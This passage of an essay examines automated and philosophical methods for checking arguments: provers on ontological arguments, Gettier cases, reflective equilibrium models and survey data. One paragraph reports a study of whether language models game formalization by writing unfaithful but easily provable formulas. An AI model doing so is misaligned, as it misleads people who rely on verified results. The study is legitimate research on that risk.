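The programs also showed that the argument works in a weaker modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility) than the one Gödel used. Critics had objected to his use of S5, a strong system in which, on the usual picture, every world is possible from every other. The provers needed only KB, which assumes that if one world is possible from another, the reverse is also true. The last step of the argument uses this assumption. Some world that is possible from ours contains a God-like being, and in that world it is necessary that there is one. If our world is possible from that one, as KB implies, then God exists here too.

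A critic can still resist the ontological argument's conclusion by doubting symmetry, one of the assumptions of S5. Nitpick found a countermodel in K, the weakest standard system, which assumes nothing about which worlds are possible from which. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) reports another in S4, which drops symmetry but keeps the other assumptions of S5. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo therefore went too far in concluding that the criticism of S5 is "provably pointless". The inconsistency in Gödel's original axioms, by contrast, can already be derived in K, so switching between these logics would not remove it.

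The most damaging result for Scott's version is modal collapse, which means that everything true is necessarily true. Suppose it is raining in Vienna. A God-like being then has the property of existing while it rains in Vienna. Being God-like necessarily implies having every property that such a being has, and there is necessarily a God-like being. So it is necessarily raining in Vienna. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel observed this in 1987, and the provers confirmed it.

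Anyone who accepts Scott's axioms and the symmetry assumption therefore has to give up the idea that anything could have been otherwise. Most people would take this as a reason to reject an axiom, but *A Simplified Variant* cites Srećko Kovač's argument that Gödel may have intended the collapse. Others have changed the axioms to avoid it, and *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists* (2020) presents a version that does so and is valid even in K. A believer can use the programs to find out which combinations of claims are available, but not to decide between them.

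In the repaired versions of Gödel's theory, one can prove that nothing could have all the non-positive properties. But if one negates the assumptions about positive properties in a corresponding way, one can prove that a being with all the non-positive properties necessarily exists. Both proofs are correct, so deciding between them requires knowing something about positive properties that is not in the proofs.

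Benzmüller's 2026 paper can also be used to estimate the provers' error rates. It turns the steps of these arguments into 294 theorems, each of which a prover must derive from the axioms without using earlier results. Six provers together proved 232 of them within 60 seconds each, so a trainer who treated a timeout as a failure would wrongly reject 21% of these valid arguments. None of the provers proved any of the 35 statements that the original study had refuted, so there is no sign here that they accept invalid arguments.

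### Anselm's argument and abstract objects

Anselm, an eleventh-century monk, argued that something than which nothing greater can be conceived must exist. In 1991 the philosophers Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta formalized his argument with three premises:

- There is a conceivable thing than which nothing greater is conceivable. ("There is" covers things that may not exist.)
- If that thing does not exist, then something greater than it is conceivable.
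- Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.

The third premise ensures that there is only one greatest conceivable thing. *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) reported that the theorem prover Prover9 had derived the conclusion from the second premise alone.

Paweł Garbacz objected in 2012 that the simplification came from the way Oppenheimer and Zalta had encoded the argument. In *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017), they accept that the encoding was not faithful and credit Garbacz with noticing some of the problems. For example, they had named God and added an axiom that God is the greatest conceivable thing before proving that there was such a thing. Prover9 treats every name as referring to something, so the axiom supplied part of what they wanted to prove. In their corrected encoding,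 the Prover9 proof needs all three premises.

Oppenheimer and Zalta still hold, correctly, that a different argument from the second premise alone is valid, but that premise is equivalent to the conclusion. In their 1991 logic, a statement that something is greater than "the greatest conceivable thing" is false if there is no such thing. If there is one, nothing conceivable is greater than it, so the second half of the premise is false either way. The whole premise is therefore true only if the greatest conceivable thing exists. The corrected Prover9 encoding uses a weaker formula: if nothing both is the greatest conceivable thing and exists, then *anything that is* the greatest conceivable thing has something conceivable greater than it. This formula is trivially true if there is no greatest conceivable thing, so the proof needs the other premises again. Both formulas are natural translations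 of the same English sentence.

Zalta's own theory of abstract objects also led to a contradiction when it was formalized on a computer. In the theory, an abstract object can "encode" a property without having it. Sherlock Holmes, for example, encodes being a detective but is not a detective. Consider an abstract object that encodes only the property of *encoding some property that one lacks*. If the object lacks this property, then it encodes a property it lacks, and so it has the property. If the object has the property, then it must lack some property it encodes, and since this is the only property it encodes, the object lacks it.

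Zalta had restricted the rules for forming properties in his theory of abstract objects to keep out a known paradox. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2017) put the theory into Isabelle in *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* and found that the paradox came back when they combined the restricted rules with the ordinary logic of complex terms, such as "the thing that is so-and-so". This was a reason to change the rules, but not to stop believing in abstract objects.

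Similarly, Garbacz used theorem provers in *Digitalizacja filozofii formalnej* to show that another philosopher's published formal ontology was inconsistent. We can't infer from these cases how common such errors are, because the researchers chose theories that were already close to formal, and a contradiction is easier to publish than a check that found nothing.

### Whether the formula means what the philosopher meant

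A prover works only with formulas, so it cannot detect when a formula mistranslates what Anselm or Gödel meant. This is the main limit of formalization as a way to verify philosophical arguments.

Even a phrase as simple as "any number" can cause trouble. Gödel's manuscript has an axiom that a conjunction of positive properties is positive, and a footnote extends this to "any number of summands". In a 2025 study, Benzmüller and Scott formalized this as a claim about every set of positive properties. That includes the empty set, whose conjunction is a property that everything has, so this universal property counts as positive. Another such set contains only the property of being God-like, and its conjunction is any property that necessarily applies to exactly the God-like beings. If no God-like being were possible, this would include the property that nothing has, so that property would be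 positive too. But it is the negation of the universal property, and a property and its negation can't both be positive. A God-like being is therefore possible.

This uses the conjunction axiom and the rule that a property and its negation are not both positive to prove a major step of the argument. Benzmüller remarks that this is arguably more than Gödel's footnote intends, and in a companion article he restricts the axiom to conjunctions of at least two properties. A computer can work out what follows from either reading, but someone has to interpret Gödel's text to decide which one he meant.

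In ethics, the choice of logic can itself distort an argument. Take a variation on a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963:

- A laboratory ought not to experiment on pigs.
- It ought to be that if the laboratory does not experiment on pigs, it does not buy anaesthetic for them.
- If it does experiment on pigs, it ought to buy anaesthetic.
- It does experiment on pigs.

These claims could easily all be true. But in the standard logic of obligation, the first two imply that the laboratory ought not to buy anaesthetic, and the last two imply that it ought to. The standard logic does not allow conflicting obligations, so a prover would report an inconsistency, and a trainer who relied on the prover would reject a reasonable set of claims. Logicians have developed other logics for duties that apply after someone has broken a duty. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) draws on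 them in a system for checking the reasoning of language models, and the system's logic can be changed.

Mathematicians also have to worry about translation. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also examines a collection of mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026. About 290 of them came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean's checks could easily have assumed so.

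Still, mathematicians can often overcome the problem. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Nobody had to read all 17 million lines, because several independent programs checked the proof and two others confirmed that it proved exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts had already vetted that version, and Loeffler and Stoll had reported on it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) before there was a proof.

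This worked because mathematicians largely agree on what a prime number is and on which axioms to start from. A similar library for philosophy would need definitions of "wrong", "positive" and "can suffer", and philosophers often disagree about these. They could still build libraries of rival definitions, which would at least let them see which conclusions depend on which definition.

When definitions get long, mathematicians have another safeguard. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post says its author has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the difficult ones. The post argues that the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's code proves it. Mathematicians already had a proof of the theorem,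 and a botched version of the statement would probably have been false and so impossible to prove. Philosophers can't use this check on arguments for God's existence, because they don't already know whether the conclusion is true, and a botched version can be easier to prove, as it was with Anselm's argument.

### Language models as translators

Language models can now write the formulas. Benzmüller used Anthropic's model Claude to translate thirty formal theories about Gödel's argument from Isabelle to Lean. A separate program compared 548 statements with the originals and found them identical, and Lean checked every proof, so the result does not depend on Claude being reliable. Such an exact comparison was possible because both languages are formal. No program can make one when the original is in English. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) calls automating the comparison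 of meanings a fundamental challenge, and *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations of whether a formal proof follows the original reasoning relied on rough substitutes, such as asking another language model.

A model might also cheat by writing formulas that are easy to prove but don't match the original. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models on 303 logic problems in Lean. When a model wrote the formulas and the proof together, there was no systematic cheating. Precision on definite answers was 94–98%, and in most of the errors the formulas were faithful. Writing the formulas and the proof in separate steps changed where unfaithful translations occurred but did not remove them. According to the paper, current methods miss some kinds of unfaithfulness altogether.

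These are good results, but the problems were logic exercises, whose terms rarely need interpreting. Philosophical arguments are likely to be harder, and published error rates for them are scarce. The chance of an error also grows with the number of statements to translate. Scott's version of Gödel's argument has five axioms and three definitions. If a model translated each of them faithfully 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right only about 66% of the time.

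*FaithformBench* (2026) points out that a faithful translation must also preserve the author's mistakes, so a step that doesn't follow in the original shouldn't follow in the translation either. Philosophers often break this rule on purpose when they read an argument charitably and add an obvious missing premise, such as that pigs are animals. But a model that adds premises too freely will hide real gaps in the reasoning.

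The closest thing to a test on ordinary philosophical prose is a test on peer reviews, which also contain informal arguments with unstated premises. In *ReviewScore* (2025), a language model reconstructs a reviewer's criticism of a paper as premises and a conclusion, then translates them into first-order logic, with a key that gives the English meaning of each symbol. The program Z3 checks whether the argument is valid, and the model judges whether it is circular. To check that the translation is faithful, the model uses the key to translate the formulas back into English.

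Translating the formal version back into English would catch a dropped "not" or a premise whose subject had changed, but probably not the mistakes in the cases above. If the key for Gödel's argument defines P as "is positive", the translation will contain the word "positive" even if the axioms are equally true of a pebble. Oppenheimer and Zalta's faulty axiom about God would be translated as Anselm's own words, "God is that than which nothing greater can be conceived".

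## How counterexamples test a theory

A program can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but someone still has to decide whether to believe the premises. When a premise is a general claim, philosophers usually test it by looking for a counterexample, a real or imagined case in which the claim is false.

The argument about pigs began with the premise that killing an animal to gain medical knowledge is wrong if the animal can suffer. Suppose a laboratory could kill one pig and learn how to cure a disease that will otherwise kill a million children. The premise implies that killing the pig would be wrong, but most people would probably judge it permissible. If they are right, the premise is false and the argument is unsound.

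One such case is enough to refute the premise, because the premise covers every animal and every experiment. But the method is only a partial verifier, because no number of cases in which people agree with the premise could prove it. There might be an exception nobody has thought of.

### Gettier's two cases

The most famous counterexamples in modern philosophy concern knowledge. In the 1950s, A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm each proposed, roughly, that a person knows a claim if and only if the claim is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Philosophers call this the justified-true-belief theory, or JTB. It requires truth because nobody can know something false, and justification to exclude lucky guesses.

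In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. His argument assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, for instance because the evidence is misleading. It also assumes that if someone is justified in believing one claim, and believes a second because they deduced it from the first, they are justified in believing the second too.

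In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job and, although he doesn't know it, he also has ten coins in his pocket.

Smith's conclusion is true, he believes it, and by the second assumption he is justified in believing it. JTB therefore implies that he knows it. But it seems clear that he doesn't, because the coins in his own pocket make his belief true, and he has not counted them.

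In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. As far as Smith remembers, Jones has always owned one, and he has just offered Smith a lift in a Ford. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks Barcelona at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. This follows from his belief about Jones, because an "either-or" claim is true if one half is. In fact, Jones has sold his Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is again justified and true, yet he seems not to know it.

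If these judgements are right, the three conditions are not enough for knowledge. The cases don't show that any of the conditions is unnecessary.

### Why the repairs failed

Smith reasons from a false premise in both cases. In the first it is that Jones will get the job, and in the second that Jones owns a Ford. An obvious repair is to add a fourth condition, that the belief must not rest on a false premise. The theory then correctly implies that Smith lacks knowledge.

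The best-known problem for this repair is a case that Alvin Goldman published in 1976 and credited to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through an area where, unknown to him, the residents have put up many fake barns that look real from the road. By chance he looks at the only real one and thinks, "That's a barn." His belief is true and justified, and he did not infer it from anything false, since he just saw the barn. Yet many philosophers judge that he doesn't know it is a barn, because he would have thought the same about any of the fakes. One could reply that Henry silently assumes that anything that looks like a barn in that area is one. But if silent assumptions count as premises, the new condition may exclude much ordinary knowledge, because people make many such assumptions and some of them are false.

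This is weaker evidence than Gettier's cases because philosophers disagree about whether Henry knows, as *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* notes. The judgement is clearer in a case of Chisholm's, in which someone mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is out of sight. But it is less clear that this belief escapes the repair, because "that animal is a sheep" could count as a false premise.

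In 1994, Linda Zagzebski gave a general reason to expect such counterexamples. Suppose a theory defines knowledge as true belief plus some further condition, and a false belief can meet that condition. We can then start with such a belief and change the story so that a second piece of luck makes it true. The belief now counts as knowledge under the theory, even though it is true only by luck. A philosopher can prevent this by choosing a condition that no false belief could meet. But our evidence for most of our beliefs about the world doesn't guarantee that they are true, so on such a theory we might know very little.

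Philosophers have proposed many other conditions since 1963. Robert Shope's survey *The Analysis of Knowledge* contains dozens of examples of philosophers giving up an interesting account because it clashed with a judgement about a particular case. No replacement has won general acceptance, and Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge cannot be broken down into a state of the person's mind and a separate fact about the world. Still, the episode persuaded most specialists that JTB is false. David Lewis, who thought that philosophical theories are hardly ever refuted conclusively, allowed that Gettier may have refuted this one.

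### What a counterexample requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formal version of Gettier's argument. In words, it runs:

1. Someone could stand to a claim as Smith does in the story.
2. Necessarily, anyone who does so has a justified true belief but not knowledge.
3. So there could be a justified true belief that is not knowledge.

The conclusion contradicts JTB because JTB is a claim about all possible cases. For the same reason, it doesn't matter that Smith never existed. The argument works only if the case is possible and the judgement about it is right.

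Nobody doubts that Gettier's cases are possible, but in other debates the main dispute is whether the counterexample is possible. Some philosophers argue against the view that consciousness is wholly physical by describing a "zombie", a being physically identical to a human but with no experiences. Both sides can agree that the view is false if zombies are possible. A model finder would not settle whether zombies are possible, because it can also return impossible worlds, such as the one with a pig that was not an animal.

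The second premise is stronger than it looks. Williamson pointed out that a short story leaves many details open, and some ways of filling them in change the verdict. For example, if a well-informed secretary had also told Smith that the successful candidate had ten coins in his pocket, Smith might know it. Williamson therefore replaces "necessarily" with a claim about what would be true if someone were in Smith's situation. Readers still have to supply the ordinary details, and two readers who disagree about Smith may have supplied different ones.

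Even a small error rate in these judgements matters if one counterexample is enough to reject a theory. Suppose philosophers test the true theory of knowledge on 200 cases, and each judgement is 99% reliable, with independent errors. The chance that at least one mistaken judgement conflicts with the theory is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, so philosophers who insisted on a perfect record would probably reject the true theory. Experiments have tested whether people outside philosophy share the judgement about Smith, but the problem would remain even if everyone did.

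### Weatherson's defence of simple theories

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that philosophers who study knowledge give up theories too easily when they face counterexamples. He thinks moral philosophers usually handle them better. For example, utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, implies that it can be right to punish an innocent person. Most people judge such punishment wrong, and their judgment counts against the theory, but few philosophers treat it as an immediate refutation.

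Theories have corrected judgements before. People once classified whales as fish and denied that the sun was a star. Weatherson argues that they could have discovered their mistake about whales without learning anything new about whales, by noticing that most fish share something more important than living in water.

Another of Weatherson's examples comes from Gilbert Ryle, who held that an innocent act such as scratching one's head is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Calling it either does sound odd. Paul Grice's explanation was that speakers usually mention that an act was voluntary only when they have some reason to, such as a suspicion that it was wrong. So "he scratched his head voluntarily" is misleading but true. Grice's theory contradicts the judgement Ryle relied on, but it explains why people make that judgement, using general facts about conversation that philosophers have other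 reasons to accept.

Weatherson proposes four tests for a theory of a concept:

- It should conflict with as few judgements about cases as possible. Conflicts matter less if the judgement is weak, the case is fantastic, or there is a good explanation of why people would get it wrong.
- It should not have unacceptable general consequences, such as making the best decision depend on how someone describes the options.
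- It should connect the concept to other theoretically important ones.
- It should be simple.

The last two tests rely on David Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others. Being an electron, for example, is more natural than being either an electron or a Tuesday. On Weatherson's account, a word refers to whichever property best combines naturalness with a fit to how people use the word. Gettier's cases count against JTB, but it may do better than its rivals on the other tests. The theory that everyone knows every true claim is very simple, but it conflicts with far too many judgements. Weatherson doesn't commit to JTB, calling its truth possible "although perhaps not likely".

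This approach could help us decide what to give up when attractive claims conflict, which a consistency check leaves open. Weatherson gives four such claims about knowledge: (1) people with the same evidence know the same things; (2) we know a lot about the world around us; (3) some victims of massive deception, who have few true beliefs about their surroundings, have the same evidence as we do; and (4) whatever anyone knows is true. These can't all be true, since the first three imply that the victims know things that are false. Weatherson suggests finding out which three of the four a fairly natural relation could satisfy.

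One objection is that anyone who says Smith knows has merely changed the meaning of "know". Weatherson replies that if every change of use changed the meaning, people who said that whales are fish would not have been wrong, since they were using "fish" in their own sense. More plausibly, they meant what we mean by "fish" and made a mistake.

Another objection comes from psychology. Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis gave people 90 seconds to list the attributes of things such as oranges and olives, and found that hardly any attribute applied to every member of a category like "fruit". Perhaps knowledge also has no short definition, only a cluster of typical features. Weatherson replies, drawing on William Ramsey, that if a concept is a cluster, it should be easy to find instances that lack some feature on any proposed list, just as some games have no winners. But almost all the counterexamples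 to theories of knowledge are cases that have every feature on the list and still aren't knowledge.

The most serious reply, which Weatherson credits to Peter Klein, uses Weatherson's own standard. Gettier's cases suggest that a justified true belief can be of two kinds: either its justification is connected to its truth, or it is both justified and true by coincidence. If so, JTB groups together two different things and is not very natural. Weatherson finds this compelling at first sight, and regards it as the right way to use a counterexample because it identifies a fault in the theory itself, not only a conflict with a judgement. Few of the later counterexamples in Shope's book could be used this way. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* also criticizes Weatherson's defence and offers a new one, but concludes that knowledge is not justified true belief.

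Weatherson makes a good case that one contrary judgement should not always refute a theory. But philosophers have no agreed way to measure naturalness, and Weatherson, following Lewis, takes the notion as basic. Klein and a defender of JTB could agree about every case and still disagree about which theory is more natural. His method replaces some disputed judgements about cases with disputed judgements about theories.

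### Reflective equilibrium

If neither theories nor judgements always take priority, we need a way to adjust them to each other. In 1955 Nelson Goodman proposed a method for rules of logic and of learning from experience. On his account, a rule is justified if it fits the inferences people accept, and an inference is justified if it fits accepted rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, people change whichever they are less willing to keep. Goodman admitted that this was circular but thought the circle was a virtuous one.

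John Rawls brought the method into ethics and, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called its end state "reflective equilibrium". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls started only from considered judgements, which people make when they know the relevant facts, are not frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain from the answer. He also set aside judgements that people make with little confidence. Critics object that some of these could be useful. For example, a person with extreme political views might feel some hesitant sympathy for equality, and might have built on it if the method had not excluded it at the start.

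The case of the million children might persuade someone who began with the premise about pigs to change the principle, so that killing an animal that can suffer is permissible if it saves more lives than it takes. But humans are also animals that can suffer, so the new principle would allow a surgeon to kill one unwilling patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think this is wrong. The person might restrict the principle to other species, but they would then need a reason for treating humans differently. They might find one, give up their judgement about the pig, or accept that the surgeon may kill the patient. They have reached equilibrium when their principles and judgements agree and they see no reason for further changes.

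In narrow reflective equilibrium, one looks for principles that fit one's initial judgements and corrects those judgements only slightly. Rawls favoured the wide version, in which one also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other subjects, such as psychology. Ideally one would consider every plausible principle and argument, but Rawls doubted anyone could.

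### A formal model

Critics have complained that this description is too vague to test. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, responded with a model that a computer can run. It starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic, their negations, and the logical connections between them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. Their theory is a consistent set of sentences, called principles, together with everything the principles imply. The model gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

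score = (α_A × account) + (α_S × systematicity) + (α_F × faithfulness)

The three weights, written α, add up to 1. Each of the other quantities is at most 1 and has a precise definition:

- *Account* measures how well the theory fits the current commitments. The model adds 1 point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or does not imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which the person has no view. It divides the total by the number of sentences (counting a sentence and its negation as one), squares the result and subtracts it from 1.
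- *Systematicity* rewards theories that derive a lot from a few principles. It is 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences in the theory)².
- *Faithfulness* measures how many of the starting commitments survive. The calculation is the same as for account, with 1 point for each starting commitment that the person has dropped or reversed, and no penalty for new ones.

The dispute over JTB provides a small example, with made-up inputs. The example uses four sentences: "JTB is true"; "someone who sees a cup in front of them in good light knows it is there"; "a lucky guesser does not know"; and "Smith does not know". JTB implies the second and third sentences and contradicts the fourth. A philosopher starts out committed to the last three sentences and considers three positions. The first is to adopt JTB and accept that Smith knows. The second is to reject JTB and use the three judgements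 themselves as principles. The third is to adopt JTB but still judge that Smith does not know.

| Position (illustrative) | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Score with weights 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt JTB, change the judgement about Smith | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | **0.994** | 0.972 |
| List the three judgements | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.863 | **0.988** |
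| Adopt JTB, keep the judgement about Smith | 0.9375 | 1 | 1 | 0.978 | 0.969 |

The weights are in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness. The list's systematicity is 1 − ((3 − 1)/4)² = 0.75, because it has three principles and four sentences (the judgement about Smith implies that JTB is false). With the first set of weights, which Beisbart and colleagues used for their main examples, Weatherson's defence of JTB succeeds. With the second set, which gives little weight to systematicity, the list of judgements scores highest. The list scores higher than the first position whenever the weight on faithfulness is more than four times the weight on systematicity.

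Weatherson would say that a list of judgements is not a theory, and so that the second set of weights is wrong. The model shows what the two sides disagree about but doesn't settle which weights to use. Beisbart and colleagues consider several possibilities, including that the right weights depend on the topic or that each person may choose their own. They concede that letting each person choose could make the method seem arbitrary.

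The score also depends on which sentences are on the list. Suppose we added "knowledge is justified true belief, except in cases like Smith's". This is a single principle, so it would get the maximum score for systematicity, and it would fit all three judgements. It would therefore score 1 with any weights, although it explains nothing. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles off the list. But then someone has to decide in advance which principles are too complicated, which is the judgement about naturalness that Klein and Weatherson were arguing over.

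### Whether the process ends in one place

In the model, a person reaches equilibrium by choosing the theory with the highest score given their commitments, then the commitments with the highest score given that theory, and repeating until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always ends. Each change raises the score, so the person can never return to an earlier position, and there are only finitely many positions.

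A stable end point need not be the best one. A person who changes only the theory or only the commitments at each step can get stuck at a point where changing either one alone doesn't help but changing both would. This was rare in the simulations. In a sample of 500 random starting points for one set of seven sentences, 95% of the end points had the highest possible score. Of these, 75% were also full equilibria, in which the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. When the researchers instead varied the weights at random, the figures were 88% and 65%.

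The end point does not have to be unique. In one example, a person starts with five mutually consistent commitments. Two rival principles each imply three of the five and contradict another. The principles cannot both be true, but the positions built on them get exactly the same score. The program chooses between them at random, so the same person could start from the same beliefs on two occasions, reason equally well, and end up with incompatible theories.

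To measure how often this happens, Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, generated 13,000 random sets of logical connections among seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to only one. Two people who start from different beliefs are much less likely to agree. Among the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same in only 27%.

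The process did make people's views more compatible. Freivogel also looked at every pair in which both starting points led to some full equilibrium. Only 7% of the starting positions in these pairs could be combined without contradiction, compared with 31% of the end points. The process also reduced the number of different positions. When Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each of 30 sets of connections, the typical set had 870 that reached full equilibrium, and these led to only 22 different end points. Still, reflection didn't settle any question for people who could start anywhere, because for every sentence in every set, some end points included it and others included its negation.

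These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Freivogel chose weights that made full equilibria common and left out the runs that did not reach one. They may also understate it, because real people don't start with random beliefs and can learn from one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a separate model of a whole community and also found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to settle on a few equilibria, even though each member was guaranteed to reach one.

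### Errors in the starting judgements

A deeper objection is that a person who starts with bad judgements may end up with a consistent theory that preserves them. Richard Brandt argued that a person's confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think it credible, so making such beliefs fit together may only produce a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath give the example of someone whose considered judgement is that morality requires killing at random.

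Suppose a man judges that he ought to kill a passer-by on each of three different occasions, and then adopts a single principle that implies all three judgements. In the formal model he scores 1 with any weights, because his theory fits his commitments perfectly, it has only one principle, and he has given up nothing he started with. A person with the opposite judgements and the opposite principle would also score 1. A trainer who used this score as a verifier would therefore accept both theories.

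In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel tested a milder form of the objection, that people who use the method hardly change their minds. The study compared the model with two simpler procedures. One reduces the starting beliefs to a few principles and keeps whatever follows from them. The other keeps all the starting beliefs unless they are inconsistent, in which case it drops one at random. In 11,250 simulations, the model moved further from the starting beliefs and removed more inconsistencies, but only when the weights favoured account and systematicity. This shows that the method need not be conservative, though not whether the changes are improvements, because the simulations had no true answers for comparison.

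Defenders reply that the objection works mainly against narrow reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the random killer to a scientist unshakeably committed to creationism. The scientist could follow every accepted procedure and still reach absurd conclusions, but few people would blame the scientific method. T. M. Scanlon adds that someone who searches conscientiously for equilibrium may still not be justified in accepting the principles they reach. Others can ask where that person's judgements came from and whether each revision was reasonable.

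In the wide version, a theory about the source of a judgement can be a reason to give up that judgement. Peter Singer, a critic of the method, considers why people object more to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than to diverting the trolley so that it kills someone else. He suggests that humans evolved strong emotional reactions to close-range violence, but not to killing by means such as switches and trolleys, which did not yet exist. Singer thinks that such reactions carry no moral weight. Defenders of the method say that anyone persuaded by this argument can take it into account in reaching equilibrium. Singer replied that a method which can absorb any criticism is "close to vacuous". Scanlon concedes much of this, but points out that the method still excludes some views, such as the view that one class of judgements is beyond revision.

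A background theory can correct a judgement only if it has support other than that judgement. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version of reflective equilibrium, required background theories to have support that does not come from the judgements behind the principles being tested. The random killer gains nothing by citing a theory of human nature that he accepts only because it fits his urge to kill.

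How well the method corrects errors also depends on how they are distributed. If most of a person's judgements are right and the mistakes are scattered, a simple theory that fits the majority will conflict with the mistakes and so help reveal them. But if the mistakes have a common cause, the simplest theory may be the prejudice that produced them. Weatherson notes that for thousands of years, slavery seemed acceptable to many people. A slave-owner who looked for principles to fit his judgements about who may own whom could have found simple ones that few of his own judgements contradicted, though the judgements of the people he owned would have been better evidence.

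## How reliable judgements about cases are

Gettier's counterexamples depend on the verdict that Smith doesn't know, and for decades most philosophers checked such verdicts only against their own and their colleagues' reactions. Since about 2000, experimental philosophers have put the cases to large numbers of people. They have no independent list of correct verdicts to check the answers against, so they look for influences that have nothing to do with the truth, such as which of two cases a person read first. If such an influence changes people's verdicts on a case, some of those verdicts must be wrong.

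### Gettier's cases around the world

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave students at Rutgers University a story about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years. Bob therefore believes that Jill drives an American car. He has not heard that a thief took the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it.

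| Students' background | Really knows | Only believes | Share answering "really knows" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 17 | 49 | 26% |
| East Asian | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| Indian subcontinent | 14 | 9 | 61% |

Most Western students gave the answer that philosophers expect, but most of the others did not. The researchers had predicted the East Asian result from psychological work suggesting that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity and Westerners by causes, since Bob's belief closely resembles ordinary knowledge except for its odd causal history. They had no explanation for the Indian result. If the differences were real, philosophers who appealed to what "we" would say about a case might be describing only their own culture.

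But two of the three groups had only 23 members. A result of 13 out of 23 means the true share among East Asian students could easily have been anywhere from about 37% to 74%. The researchers also compared several groups on several stories, which raises the chance that some differences look significant by luck.

Other researchers could not reproduce the result. FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed attempt from 2015 by Kim and Yuan, who found no evidence of a cultural difference over the car story. Two other attempts also failed. Stich then helped collect evidence against his earlier claim. *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015) reported that people in four cultural groups, in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, all distinguish some justified true beliefs from knowledge.

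In the largest of these follow-ups, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues recruited 2,838 people at 24 sites, who answered in 17 languages. In their story, Paul's wife Mary is hours late home from work. He telephones a hospital and hears that a patient with her name has arrived after a car crash, so he believes Mary is in a hospital. The patient is a different woman, but Mary really is in a hospital, a few miles away, after a heart attack. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the story or thought Paul's belief unjustified, which left 2,230.

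The results depended heavily on how the question was worded. The first version asked whether Paul knew that his wife was in hospital. At 13 of the 24 sites, the answers did not differ significantly from an even split. In France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran, and among Bedouins in Israel, most people said that he knew. The second version asked people to choose between saying that Paul knew and saying that he thought he knew but did not actually know. Given this choice, roughly 70–90% of people at 23 of the sites denied that he knew. The exception was the Bedouin group, which had only 21 members.

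Machery and colleagues reasonably prefer the second question, because people sometimes say "he knew" when they mean that he felt certain. But the second question may also lead people towards the expected answer, since "he thought he knew" describes Paul so well. The survey had no story of ordinary knowledge, so it can't show how many people would choose that answer even about someone who knew. The four-country study included such a story. Later, many laboratories jointly tested 4,724 people in 19 regions on three stories, each in a Gettier version and an ordinary version. Participants were 1.86 times as likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary versions, though the difference varied in size from story to story.

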